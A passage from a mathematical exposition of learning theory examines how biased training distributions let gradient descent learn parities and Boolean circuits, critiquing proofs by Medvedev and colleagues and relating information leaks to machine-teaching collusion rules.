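| 2 | −1 | +1 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/16 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5/16 |

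Under $D_S$ the three relevant coordinates share a value $s$, and the label is $s^3 = s$. So $x_1$ always equals the label, and the average of $x_1$ times the label is 1. On the uniform half that average is 0, so the correlation on the mixture is ½. The same holds for $x_2$ and $x_3$. The coordinates $x_4$ and $x_5$ are each fair coins independent of the label in both halves, so their correlations with it are 0.

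This calculation works for every odd $k \geq 3$, because $s^k = s$. The gap between ½ and 0 does not shrink as $d$ or $k$ grows, so a learner can find the support by estimating $d$ averages and keeping the coordinates whose averages are above ¼. For $d = 50$ and $k = 25$, 300 examples are enough to identify all the coordinates correctly with more than 99% probability, by a standard tail bound. Label noise multiplies each correlation by $1 - 2\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the gap is 0.4, and 500 examples are enough.

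### How gradient descent uses the correlation

A neural network's first gradient step computes the same averages as this procedure. Medvedev and colleagues analyse layerwise training, a simplified method that trains the first layer, freezes it, and then trains the second. Their network has $4d + 6$ ReLU neurons, one for each combination of an output weight $a_j = \pm 1$ and a bias $b_j$ between $-d-1$ and $d+1$. All input weights $w_j$ start at zero. The two neurons with the same bias have opposite output weights and cancel, so the network initially outputs 0 on every input.

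With half the squared error as the loss, one gradient step of size $s$ on the average loss gives

$$w_j = s\, a_j\, \mathbf{1}[b_j \geq 0]\; \mathbb{E}_{D'}[\,y\,x\,] .$$

The last factor is the vector of correlations between the coordinates and the label, which is ½ on $S$ and 0 elsewhere. With $s = 2$, every neuron with a non-negative bias gets weight $a_j$ on each relevant coordinate and 0 on the others. In the example, 14 of the 26 neurons now compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) + b)$, and the other 12 output 0. With label noise, the step size must be $2/(1-2\eta)$ to give the same weights. The published argument leaves out this correction.

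After this step the network can no longer respond to $x_4$ or $x_5$. The original problem had 32 inputs, and what is left is a function of one number $z = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with four possible values. Training the second layer has to find coefficients that make the output alternate in sign from each value to the next. Four neurons are enough:

$$g(z) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z+1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z+1) .$$

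At $z = 3$ this is $9 - 8 = 1$, at $z = 1$ it is $3 - 4 = -1$, at $z = -1$ it is $-3 + 4 = 1$, and at $z = -3$ it is $-9 + 8 = -1$. When the first layer is frozen, the squared loss is convex in the output coefficients, so SGD approaches the best coefficients.

Training on the biased half alone would not be enough. Under $D_S$ the sum $z$ is always 3 or −3, so its sign predicts every label. On uniform inputs, that predictor is wrong whenever $z = \pm 1$, which is 75% of the time. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, observed a similar failure with independently biased coordinates. Their fully connected networks reached zero training loss on strongly biased inputs but still had non-negligible error on uniform ones. They attribute this to the number of −1s, which stays within a narrow range under a biased distribution. The uniform half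 of $D'$ supplies the missing cases, where $z = \pm 1$.

### Why accuracy carries over to uniform inputs

The guarantee for the target follows from the fact that $D'$ contains it. For any predictor $h$,

$$L_{D',f}(h) = \tfrac12 L_{D,f}(h) + \tfrac12 L_{D_S,f}(h),$$

where $D$ is the uniform distribution. If labels flip with probability $\eta < \tfrac12$ on every input, no predictor can have an error below $\eta$ on $D_S$. An error of at most $\eta + \epsilon$ on $D'$ therefore implies

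$$L_{D,f}(h) \leq 2(\eta + \epsilon) - \eta = \eta + 2\epsilon .$$

The excess error on uniform inputs is at most twice the excess error on the mixture. With 10% label noise, for example, a predictor with 11% error on the mixture has at most 12% error on uniform inputs. Medvedev and colleagues use this step in their proof of a different f-PDS theorem, where half of the training data also come from the target.

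The flip probability may vary from input to input, as long as it never exceeds one half. The parity is then the best prediction on every input, so no predictor can offset its errors on the uniform half by beating the parity on $D_S$. Without this condition, the bound can fail. In the five-bit example, suppose the label is always flipped when the three relevant coordinates agree. The parity is then wrong on 1/4 of the uniform inputs and 5/8 of the training inputs. Its negation is wrong on 3/4 of the uniform inputs but only 3/8 of the training inputs, so minimising training error would favour the predictor that is worse on uniform inputs.

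For noiseless parities, the discrepancy bound is again loose, and would still allow a target error of 25% after perfect training. The mixture gives a better bound because it has no additive term. If the target makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training distribution, the bound is $1/\alpha$ times the excess training error. A larger share of biased data strengthens the first gradient step but weakens this guarantee. *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a later application of f-PDS, trains on an equal mixture of $k$ distributions, so the same argument gives a factor of $k$ for each component.

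### What Daniely and Malach proved

The mixture comes from *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* by Daniely and Malach (2020), who wanted a problem that gradient descent can solve and linear methods cannot. Many earlier theorems about neural networks covered only problems that linear methods could also solve. A linear method here computes a fixed list of features of the input, chosen without looking at the data, and learns only how to weight them. Kernel methods are linear in this sense, and so is a network whose weights stay so close to their starting values that training only reweights fixed features. Daniely and Malach trained and tested on the same mixture, so their theorem involves no distribution shift.

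Their negative result concerns the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\hat{y})$ for a label $y$ and an output $\hat{y}$. Take any $N$ features with values between −1 and 1, and let the vector of learned weights have length at most $B$. If $k \leq d/16$, there is a support $S$ for which the loss on the mixture is at least

$$\frac12 - \frac{\sqrt{N}\,B}{2^k\sqrt2} .$$

For $k = 25$, a million features and $B = 1{,}000$, the loss is at least 0.479. The loss can get close to zero only if the number of features or the length of the weight vector grows exponentially with $k$.

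The proof uses only the uniform half of the mixture. As in the statistical-query bound, each feature can correlate noticeably with only a limited number of parities, and there are at least $16^k$ parities of size $k$. An average parity is therefore almost uncorrelated with all $N$ features, so the loss on uniform inputs stays close to 1, the loss of always outputting 0. The loss on $D_S$ could be zero, so the average loss over the two halves is at least about ½. The bound cannot be raised above ½, because the sum of the relevant coordinates divided by $k$ has exactly that loss. Linear methods can learn something from the mixture, but what they learn does not help on uniform inputs. The bound applies to the hinge loss and does not directly limit the number of misclassified inputs.

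Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, sharpened the separation by reducing the share of biased data to a small $\alpha$. When the support has about $\log d$ coordinates, polynomial-size kernels then improve the squared loss by little more than $\alpha/2$ over always outputting 0. Gradient descent still reaches zero loss after one step, but the network is specially designed, with a built-in module that multiplies the selected coordinates. Their biased inputs do not depend on $S$.

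Daniely and Malach's positive theorem covers a more ordinary network than the one in the 2026 paper. It has $2q$ neurons with a ReLU activation capped at 6. Their input weights start at random values from $\{-1, 0, 1\}$, and both layers train throughout. In the first step, a penalty on large weights exactly cancels the initial input weights, so only the gradient remains. However, the initial weights still determine which inputs activate a neuron, which could create spurious correlations with irrelevant coordinates.

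The proof relies on neurons whose initial weights on $S$ sum to zero. Switching $S$ from all $+1$ to all $-1$ does not affect whether such a neuron is active, but it reverses the label when $k$ is odd, so the contributions of $D_S$ to the irrelevant weights cancel exactly. On the uniform half, these contributions are usually tiny, for the same reason that linear methods fail. With probability at least $1/(14\sqrt{k})$, a neuron satisfies all the conditions and ends up approximately proportional to the sum over $S$, so a large enough network contains many such neurons. The rest of the proof shows that later steps barely change the first layer while the second layer learns the alternating signs.

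The theorem allows odd supports up to order $d^{1/10}$, but its error bound is informative only for much smaller ones. After $T$ steps the error is at most of order

$$\frac{k^{10}}{q} + \frac{k^8}{\sqrt{q}} + \frac{qk}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{k^2\sqrt{q}}{T} .$$

The second term is small only if $q$ is well above $k^{16}$, and the third then requires $d$ to be well above $k^{34}$. Ignoring constants, even $k = 7$ requires about $5 \times 10^{28}$ coordinates. The separation from linear methods still holds asymptotically, since a support of size $d^{1/35}$ eventually exceeds any multiple of $\log d$. The theorem also assumes noiseless labels and exact gradients over the whole distribution, so it does not give the number of examples needed.

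Daniely and Malach's only experiment used images instead of the mixture. The task was to decide whether the sum of the digits in a strip of handwritten numerals was even or odd. With one digit, a network of 512 hidden neurons and several linear methods performed about equally well. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the linear methods barely beat chance. Every image in the strip was relevant and the digits were random, so the experiment supports the comparison with linear methods but does not test whether biased data reveal a hidden support.

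### Larger supports and finite samples

Shi, Wei and Liang (2023) removed several of these restrictions in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*. Their theorem covers supports of size up to $d/16$ and gives polynomial bounds on the number of neurons, steps and examples. The label can also be the majority vote of $r$ parities on separate blocks of $k$ coordinates, where $r$ is odd. For each block, some training inputs have all of that block's coordinates equal to $+1$, or all equal to $-1$, and the coordinates in the other blocks equal to 0. The network then has to find $r$ different sums, one per block.

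When $r = 1$, the theorem of Shi and colleagues covers the mixture of Daniely and Malach but does not require an equal split. The biased share can be as small as $2/d$, and the factor for transferring accuracy to uniform inputs is then close to 1. However, the theorem uses a very wide network, with a number of neurons polynomial in $d^{\Theta(\tau r)}$, where $\tau$ is at least 8 and controls the final error. It also requires $k$ to be odd and at least of order $\tau \log d$, so it does not cover very small supports.

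Medvedev and colleagues restated the result as a theorem about distribution shift. Their Theorem C.4 trains on the mixture of Daniely and Malach and measures the error on a separate target distribution. It allows label noise at any rate $\eta < \tfrac12$, places no restriction on the size of the support, and claims an error below $\eta + \epsilon$ for every target distribution $D$. The number of examples and the number of steps are both of order

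$$\frac{d^9}{\epsilon^3(1-2\eta)^6}\,\log^2\!\left(\frac{d}{\epsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\right).$$

For $d = 50$ the factor $d^9$ alone is about $2 \times 10^{15}$, although a few hundred examples are enough to reveal the support. In the proof, the first gradient step finds $S$ with only order $d \log d$ examples. The ninth power comes from a general convergence bound for SGD on the second layer, which does not take into account how simple the remaining problem is. The theorem therefore establishes polynomial growth but does not give a realistic estimate of the data required.

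The proof of Theorem C.4 is a sketch that computes the first gradient step and refers to an earlier proof in the paper for the rest. For odd supports and uniform targets, the argument works once the step size is corrected for noise. The first step isolates $S$, the second layer fits the parity on the mixture, and the error on the target is at most twice the error on the mixture. The argument does not establish the theorem's wider claims about even supports and arbitrary target distributions.

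### Even supports

Suppose $d = 5$ and $S = \{1, 2\}$. Under $D_S$ the relevant coordinates are $(+1, +1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, and the label is $+1$ in both cases. The product of $x_1$ with the label is $+1$ in one case and $-1$ in the other, so it averages to zero. It also averages to zero on the uniform half of the data.

The formula in the proof has the same problem. The proof gives the first step on each relevant coordinate as $\tfrac14[g(k) - g(-k)]$, where $g(z)$ is the label when the sum over $S$ is $z$, and evaluates this to ½. That is correct for odd $k$, where $g(k) = 1$ and $g(-k) = -1$, but for even $k$ both labels are 1, so the difference is zero.

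With exact gradients, all the input weights then stay at zero, so the network can only output a constant. Labels of $+1$ are more common in the mixture, so the best constant prediction is $+1$, which is wrong on 25% of the training inputs but 50% of the uniform inputs. With a finite sample, random fluctuations give small weights to relevant and irrelevant coordinates alike. The algorithm in Theorem C.4 therefore fails for even supports, and a more careful version of the same proof could not show that it works.

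One could still find the support without looking at the labels, because any two relevant coordinates agree on 75% of the training inputs, compared with 50% for other pairs. A network with random starting weights might also get some signal, because a neuron whose weights on $S$ don't sum to zero responds differently to the two settings. But the label no longer reverses between the settings, so the cancellation that protects the irrelevant coordinates in Daniely and Malach's proof disappears. Neither they nor Shi and colleagues cover this case.

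Changing the biased half so that it always sets the coordinates in $S$ to $+1$ solves the problem. The label there is then always $+1$, so it equals each relevant coordinate. The correlations are ½ on $S$ and 0 elsewhere for every $k \geq 2$, even or odd, and the factor-two bound still applies because the uniform half has not changed.

### Test distributions other than uniform

The earlier proof that Theorem C.4 refers to shows that a small average error implies a small error at every value of the sum over $S$. If the average squared error is $\delta$ and a value has probability $p$, the squared error at that value is at most $\delta/p$. Medvedev and colleagues developed this argument for a different training distribution, under which every value has probability at least $1/(d+1)$. The squared error at each value is then at most $(d+1)\delta$, and the predictor is right on every input, so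 it works for any target.

The hidden-support mixture does not have this property. For $k \geq 3$, the probability that exactly one relevant coordinate is −1 is $k/2^{k+1}$, which is exponentially small in $k$. The table compares the mixture for $k = 25$ with a target distribution in which every coordinate is independent and has mean 0.96:

| Number of −1s in $S$ | Label | Share of training inputs | Share of target inputs |
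|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 25% | 60% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.00004% | 31% |
| 2 | +1 | 0.0004% | 7.5% |
| 12 | +1 | 7.7% | practically 0 |

A million training examples contain on average 0.4 inputs with exactly one −1 in the support. A predictor that gets all such inputs wrong would still look perfect on the mixture, but it would be wrong on 31% of the target inputs. This problem doesn't arise when the target is uniform, because such inputs are just as rare there.

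At $d = 50$, a sample of the size in the theorem would include many examples of every possible number of −1s in the support, but this stops being true as the dimension grows. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 499$, a sample of $d^9 = 10^{27}$ examples would almost certainly include none with between 1 and 100 −1s in the support. The second layer has to fit the target across this gap without data, and its training penalises large weights. With the neurons that the first step creates, the best penalised fit across such a gap is a cubic curve, which changes sign at most three times, whereas the parity changes sign each time the number of −1s increases by one. The claim for arbitrary targets is therefore probably false, not just unproved, for this mixture when $k$ is large.

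Replacing the uniform half of the training data with the target $D$ is not a reliable remedy. The factor-two bound would then hold for $D$, but $D$ may have its own correlations between the label and irrelevant coordinates, which would interfere with the first gradient step.

A better fix is to balance the values of the sum. In half of the training inputs, all coordinates in $S$ equal $+1$. In the other half, the number of −1s in $S$ is uniform on $0, \dots, k$, and their positions within $S$ are random. The coordinates outside $S$ are always independent and uniform on $\pm1$. The irrelevant coordinates then have zero correlation with the label, and the relevant ones have correlation $\tfrac12$ if $k$ is even and $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2k}$ if $k$ is odd. Every value of the sum has probability at least $1/(2(k+1))$, so the step from average accuracy to accuracy on every input works again,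 for supports of either kind and for any target distribution. This $D'$ still depends on $S$, which f-PDS permits. The distribution in the earlier proof does not, because it balances the sum over all $d$ coordinates.

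## When the training distribution gives away the answer

The mixture for parities uses knowledge of the hidden support. f-PDS permits this because $D'$ may depend on $f$ in any way, so the training distribution may even contain a complete description of $f$. With that freedom, Theorem 3.2 of Medvedev and colleagues extends well beyond parities to Boolean circuits, which compute functions with AND, OR and NOT gates. For any input dimension $d$ and size $s$, there is a single neural network, with a fixed initialisation and learning rate, on which SGD f-PDS learns every function from $\{0,1\}^d$ to $\{0,1\}$ that a circuit of at most $s$ gates computes. The labels may be noisy, and the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in $d$, $s$ and $1/\epsilon$. The theorem also covers functions that neural networks of size $s$ compute with limited numerical precision. Without a shift,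 even circuits of constant depth are believed to be hard to learn.

### Storing a circuit in input frequencies

The proof writes the circuit as a string of $r$ bits and stores each bit in the frequency of one input. Read as a binary number, every input has a number between 0 and $2^d - 1$. For $i = 1, \dots, r$, the code distribution sets

$$\Pr[x = i] = \begin{cases} 2/(5r) & \text{if bit } i \text{ is } 0, \\ 3/(5r) & \text{if bit } i \text{ is } 1, \end{cases}$$

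and input 0 takes the remaining probability. To store the string 1011, for example, inputs 1 to 4 get probabilities 0.15, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15, and input 0 gets 0.45.

The learner counts how often each input occurs, reads a frequency above $1/(2r)$ as a one and a lower frequency as a zero, and rebuilds the circuit from these bits. (One line of the published proof puts the threshold at $3/(5r)$, which would make the learner misread about half of the ones.) The learner never uses the labels, so it would recover $f$ just as well if they were noisy or even completely random.

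With $r = 1{,}000$, the string can describe a circuit of about 60 gates on 50 inputs, if each gate takes two bits for its type and seven for each of its two incoming wires. An input that stores a 0 has probability 0.0004, and an input that stores a 1 has probability 0.0006. Among 1.3 million examples, they appear about 520 and 780 times respectively, and the threshold between them is 650. A standard tail bound for rare events shows that this many examples are enough to read all thousand bits correctly with 99% probability. The number needed grows as $r \log r$. The paper uses a cruder bound of order $r^2 \log r$, which gives about five billion examples.

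The proof also describes a more direct code, in which each code input gives a position in the circuit's wiring table and the entry at that position, so the learner needs to see each code input only once. For 1,000 equally likely code inputs, about 11,500 examples are enough.

The training distribution in the theorem is an equal mixture of the code distribution and the target $D$, which doubles these numbers. Because half of the mixture is $D$, accuracy on the training distribution carries over to $D$ by the same factor-two argument as for parities. However, the proof does not account for targets that put substantial probability on the code inputs. If $D$ gives input 1 a probability of 1%, the learner reads the first bit as a one whatever its value. Reducing the target's share to $1/(20r)$ fixes this, because $D$ can no longer move any frequency across the threshold. The factor for carrying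 accuracy over to $D$ rises from 2 to $20r$, which is still polynomial.

### A network that runs a program

The decoder is an ordinary program. To implement it with gradient descent, the proof uses one of the networks specially constructed so that SGD can simulate other algorithms. Such a network needs logic gates that training leaves unchanged and memory that training can write to.

Abbe and Sandon build the gates with an activation function that equals 2 for all inputs above 3/2 and $-2$ for all inputs below $-3/2$. An AND gate is a neuron that adds two incoming values, each 2 or $-2$, and subtracts 2. The total is 2 if both values are 2, and $-2$ or $-6$ otherwise, so the neuron outputs 2 in the first case and $-2$ in the others. The activation function is flat at all three totals, so the gradient with respect to the incoming weights is zero and SGD never alters the gate.

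Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight. The gates operate control neurons, which determine whether the gradient reaches that weight. If it does and the network's output is wrong, one SGD step multiplies the weight by $-1$. The reversal must be exact, so the construction fixes the learning rate and sets the starting weights by a formula that contains a 364th root.

The network stores an example only when its output is wrong, because a correct output produces no gradient. It therefore uses a random bit as its guess of the label and outputs the opposite. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the SGD step writes the example into memory with its correct label. A wrong guess changes nothing, so the network needs about twice as many examples as the algorithm it imitates. For noiseless parities with $d = 50$, it needs about 100 examples to fill its 2,550 bits of example memory, after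 which the frozen gates solve the linear equations.

The decoder for $r = 1{,}000$ needs a thousand counters of about ten bits each, or about 10,000 memory weights. To label a new input, the gates compare each count with the threshold, rebuild the circuit and evaluate it. The training labels serve only to make the network's output wrong about half the time, so that the network can update a count.

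This construction processes one example at a time. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to batches of $b$ examples with gradients rounded to multiples of $\rho$. If $\rho < 1/(8b)$, which is 1/512 for batches of 64, SGD can still imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. The gradient contains the fraction of the batch that has some property. This fraction is a multiple of $1/b$, so rounding recovers it exactly. By adding one condition at a time, the network can isolate a single example and read its bits.

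When gradients are much coarser, with $b\rho^2$ large compared with $\log d$, SGD can do no more than statistical-query algorithms. But the decoder is a statistical-query algorithm, since it needs only $r$ frequencies, each with an error below $1/(10r)$. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues prove that SGD can imitate such algorithms with batches of any size, if the gradients are precise enough for the required tolerance. So the restriction to averages, which makes parities hard to learn on uniform inputs, does not prevent SGD from learning from this kind of leak.

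If any network is allowed, "learnable by gradient descent" means only "learnable by some efficient algorithm". The theorem's network has the decoder built in, though it can't contain the answer because it is fixed before $f$ is chosen.

### The objection and the open question

The case against taking the theorem as evidence about training data has four premises:

1. f-PDS puts no limit on how $D'$ depends on $f$, so the construction satisfies the definition.
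2. The learner obtains $f$ only by decoding $D'$.
3. Whoever builds $D'$ must already have a circuit for $f$.
4. Someone who has a circuit for $f$ can run it on new inputs and gains nothing by training a network to do the same.

If all four hold, the theorem gives no reason to think that well-chosen data could make circuits learnable in practice. The first two are facts about the proof. The third is plausible because any efficient procedure for producing $D'$ from labelled examples of $f$, followed by the decoder, would be an efficient learning algorithm for circuits, and researchers believe that none exists. The fourth is the least secure in general, since developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that they already have. But they do this to get a version of the larger model that takes less compute to run, whereas the decoder only returns the circuit that someone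 encoded in $D'$.

Medvedev and colleagues accept the objection. They call the encoding a form of "cheating" and say that the theorem helps refine the question. To address the problem, they restrict the learner to SGD on a regular neural network, which in their view does not process leaked information. In Open Question 3.3, they ask whether every function of $d$ inputs that a neural network of size $s$ can represent is f-PDS learnable by standard gradient descent. The network being trained must have a standard activation function and standard initialisation, and the running time and number of samples must both be polynomial in $d$ and $s$. "Standard initialisation" means drawing the weights from a fixed, reasonable distribution, such as a Gaussian, whose parameters do not depend on $f$. The question as printed does not mention $\epsilon$, although the definition of f-PDS lets the running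 time and number of samples depend on it.

The restriction defeats the frequency code. In an ordinary network, the frequency of an input only determines how much its label counts in the average loss. Training on the code half would teach the network the labels of about a thousand inputs, and the target half would be as hard to learn as before. But nobody has proved that the restriction defeats every code. Because $D'$ determines the average gradient at each step, a distribution designed with full knowledge of $f$ might steer the weights towards a network that computes $f$. The answer to the question would then be yes, and premises 3 and 4 would still apply.

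### Older rules against coding

Research on machine teaching, in which a helpful teacher chooses labelled examples of a target concept, has long faced the same problem. If teacher and learner agree on an order of all inputs and all concepts, the teacher can present the $j$th input to convey the $j$th concept. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) gives this as an example of a coding trick. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) says a teacher should not be allowed to encode a Boolean formula or a neural network in the examples. Theorem 3.2 relies on exactly this kind of encoding. Coding tricks have no agreed definition, partly because, according to *Preference-based Teaching* (2017), any learner who identifies a concept exactly from chosen examples could be said to decode them.

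The strictest remedy is to require that the examples work for every learner that fits them. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that no other concept in the class fits. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the concept that needs the most examples. The class of all parities on $d$ coordinates has teaching dimension $d$. The teacher can show the $d$ inputs with exactly one $-1$, and each label shows whether the coordinate set to $-1$ is in the support.

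This requirement is too strict for circuits. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (Fallat, Kirkpatrick et al., 2022) describes a class that consists of the empty concept, which labels everything negative, and one concept for each of $m$ inputs that labels only that input positive. Teaching the empty concept takes all $m$ examples, because any input left out could be the positive one. Circuits with 50 input bits and 99 gates include such a class with $m = 2^{50}$, so their teaching dimension is about $10^{15}$.

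Allowing a small error on $D$ removes this obstacle. Without label noise, every circuit of size $s$ that fits enough random examples from $D$ is accurate, and the number of examples needed is polynomial in $s$ and $1/\epsilon$. The hard part is finding such a circuit. Medvedev and colleagues note that work on the teaching dimension concerns the number of examples and ignores computation.

In *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, Goldman and Mathias (1993) let the teacher tailor the examples to a particular learner, under a protocol designed to prevent collusion. In Fallat and colleagues' version, a learner that identifies a concept from the teacher's examples must still identify it after any correctly labelled examples are added. The empty concept then needs no examples, because the learner can assume it until a positive example appears.

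The frequency decoder fails this test because adding 200 correctly labelled copies of an input that stores a zero raises its count from about 520 to 720, and the learner reads a one. But the test also excludes the simple procedure that finds the support of a parity from the hidden-support mixture. That procedure keeps coordinates whose correlation with the label is above ¼. Suppose someone adds an equal number of correctly labelled inputs that are uniform except that an irrelevant coordinate, say $x_4$, always equals the label. The correlation of $x_4$ with the label rises to ½, while that of each relevant coordinate falls to ¼. The procedure then selects $x_4$ and no longer reliably selects the relevant coordinates. The conflict extends beyond this procedure, because positive distribution shift matters only if some correctly labelled data are worse for the learner than others, while the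 rule of Goldman and Mathias requires that extra correct data never do harm.

*PAC learning under helpful distributions* (Denis and Gilleron, 2001) came closer to the setting of f-PDS, because its examples are random and the learner only has to be approximately right. Each concept has a teaching set of polynomial size, and the running time may grow with the inverse of the probability of the least likely example in that set. Denis and Gilleron's earlier conference paper of the same title considers only distributions that give every example in the teaching set a non-zero probability. The learner has to succeed under all such distributions, so exact frequencies cannot encode a message. DNF formulas are learnable in this model, although they were not known to be learnable in Goldman and Mathias's model.

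Under this model, the training distribution can still give away the answer if a single input can encode all of it. For a parity, this can be the input that has $-1$ exactly on the support. Take a parity on $k = 25$ of $d = 50$ bits, with 10% label noise, and suppose $D'$ gives this input probability 1% and draws the other inputs uniformly. Then 500 training examples include it at least once with 99% probability. The learner treats every training input as a possible support and keeps the one that best predicts the labels, so it tests at most 500 candidates instead of all $10^{14}$ possible supports. Since $D'$ is 99% uniform, requiring it to stay close to the target distribution would not prevent leaks either.

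*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) credits Angluin and Kriķis with another proposal, which is to give the teacher and learner incompatible hypothesis spaces so that they cannot share a codebook. The restriction to standard networks has a similar effect, because the designer of $D'$ does not know the random starting weights and cannot install a decoder. This restriction suits f-PDS best of all these remedies, because it excludes the known codes but still allows the choice of data to matter.

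### Is the hidden-support mixture a leak?

The hidden-support mixture contains all the information needed to identify the parity, since a learner could find the support without any labels. Premises 3 and 4 also apply, because anyone who can build the mixture can already compute the parity.

The frequency decoder does not use the labels, so it still recovers $f$ if coin tosses replace them. Gradient descent on the mixture would then learn nothing, because no coordinate would be correlated with the label. The frequency code is also arbitrary, since one could swap the distributions of two circuits and the decoder would work equally well if told about the swap. For gradient descent, the match between distribution and function matters. If the training data are biased on a support $S'$ but the labels come from a parity on $S$, and $S$ contains at least two coordinates outside $S'$, every coordinate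 has zero correlation with the label and the first step finds nothing.

The mixture is therefore a milder leak only in that an ordinary learner can use it while fitting labels. Building such a mixture might also require less knowledge in other problems, where someone knows which features matter but not how they combine. We can't use parities to measure how much such partial knowledge helps, because their support is the only unknown. To exclude leaks by definition, we must choose $D'$ before $f$, as D-DS-PAC requires. General circuits are then believed to be too hard to learn efficiently, but parities are not.

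## One training mixture that works for every parity

A designer who doesn't know the support can bias all the coordinates instead of only the relevant ones, and for parities this is enough.

Medvedev and colleagues call this setting deterministic distribution-shift PAC learning, or D-DS-PAC. A class $H$ is D-DS-PAC learnable if there is a learning rule $A$ such that, for every target distribution $D$, some training distribution $D'$ satisfies the PDS inequality for every $f$ and every $\epsilon > 0$. Trained on $m(\epsilon)$ examples from $D'$, $A$ then has an average error on $D$ of at most $L_{D,f}(H) + \epsilon$, and it runs in time $T(\epsilon)$. In the version with label noise, $f$ ranges over the members of $H$ with their labels flipped at some rate $\eta < \tfrac12$. Compared with f-PDS, only the order of the choices differs:

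| Notion | Order of the choices |
|---|---|
| f-PDS | $A$, then $D$ and $f$, then $D'$ |
| D-DS-PAC | $A$, then $D$, then $D'$, then $f$ |

Because $D'$ is now the same for every function in the class, the input frequencies contain no information about which function generated the labels, and the learner can find out about $f$ only from the labels. This rules out the frequency code for circuits.

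### Codes in the labels

Labels can also carry a code. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) uses a definition with the same order of choices. It shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), matched training is not always best when the learner may be the best efficient algorithm for its training distribution.

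His construction starts from a class in which an $n$-bit key identifies each function, and no efficient algorithm can predict a typical member from uniform examples much better than chance. He then changes each function on $n$ designated inputs so that its value on the $i$th is the $i$th bit of its key. For $n = 50$, this alters 50 of about $10^{15}$ inputs. The probability that a billion uniform examples include any of the 50 is about 0.00004, so uniform training still fails. But if $D'$ is uniform on the designated inputs, about 420 examples are enough to include all of them with 99% probability, and the learner can then read the whole key.

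The definition also allows $D'$ to depend on the class. Pérez-Guijarro uses this in another theorem, where the class contains a single function for each input length. $D'$ can then depend on the function itself, so the frequency code works again.

He concedes that his example relies on some labelled inputs being far more informative than others, and asks whether more natural classes behave this way. Parities do, with their teaching set as the designated inputs: the $d$ inputs with exactly one −1. At $d = 50$, the learner again needs about 420 noiseless examples. With 10% label noise, it needs about 1,100 and takes a majority vote over repeated copies. Noiseless parities don't settle his question, since Gaussian elimination already learns them from uniform data. Noisy parities would be a natural example if his definition were extended to allow noise and they are as hard to learn as conjectured.

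A learner designed to use these $d$ inputs can therefore D-DS-PAC learn parities very easily. An ordinary network isn't designed this way, and fitting $d$ labels would do little to improve its predictions on other inputs. Finding a single $D'$ that also works for gradient descent is harder.

### Biasing every coordinate

The training distribution of Medvedev and colleagues is

$$D' = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Unif}(\{\pm1\}^d) + \tfrac12\, D_\mu, \qquad \mu = 1 - \frac{2}{d},$$

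where $D_\mu$ makes each coordinate $+1$ with probability $1 - 1/d$, independently of the others. Each coordinate then has mean $\mu$, and a biased input contains one −1 on average. Neither the support $S$ nor its size $k$ enters this definition.

Under $D_\mu$, the mean of a product of $t$ different coordinates is $\mu^t$, and $x_i\chi_S(x)$ is a product of $k - 1$ coordinates inside $S$ and $k + 1$ outside. For $k \geq 2$ the uniform half contributes nothing, so without noise

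$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[x_i\,\chi_S(x)] = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\,\mu^{k-1} & \text{if } i \in S, \\ \tfrac12\,\mu^{k+1} & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

With $d = 50$ and $k = 25$, $\mu$ is 0.96. The correlation is $\tfrac12 \times 0.96^{24} \approx 0.188$ for a relevant coordinate and $\tfrac12 \times 0.96^{26} \approx 0.173$ for an irrelevant one. The mixture built from $S$ gave correlations of $\tfrac12$ and 0, respectively.

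The 0.173 arises because the label and an irrelevant coordinate are both $+1$ more often than $-1$ in the biased half, even though they are independent there. The label has mean $0.96^{25} \approx 0.36$ in that half and the coordinate has mean 0.96. The product of these means is about 0.346, and halving it gives 0.173. Only the additional 0.015 for a relevant coordinate is informative.

In general, the gap between the two correlations is

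$$\Delta = \tfrac12(1 - 2\eta)\,\mu^{k-1}(1 - \mu^2) = (1 - 2\eta)\,\mu^{k-1}\,\frac{2}{d}\left(1 - \frac1d\right).$$

Since $k$ is at most $d$, the factor $\mu^{k-1}$ never falls much below $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The gap is therefore of order $1/d$ for every support size, so a single mixture works for all parities. The table gives the values for $d = 50$ without noise. The last column gives a number of examples sufficient to identify all coordinates correctly with 99% probability, calculated with the same tail bound that gave 300 examples for the mixture built from $S$. This calculation assumes that the learner knows $k$ and places its threshold halfway between the two correlations.

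| Size of $S$ | Correlation inside $S$ | Correlation outside $S$ | Gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.425 | 0.391 | 0.033 | 66,000 |
| 25 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.015 | 340,000 |
| 49 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.006 | 2.4 million |

For $k = 25$, not knowing the support in advance thus multiplies the number of examples by more than a thousand, though the number is still polynomial in $d$.

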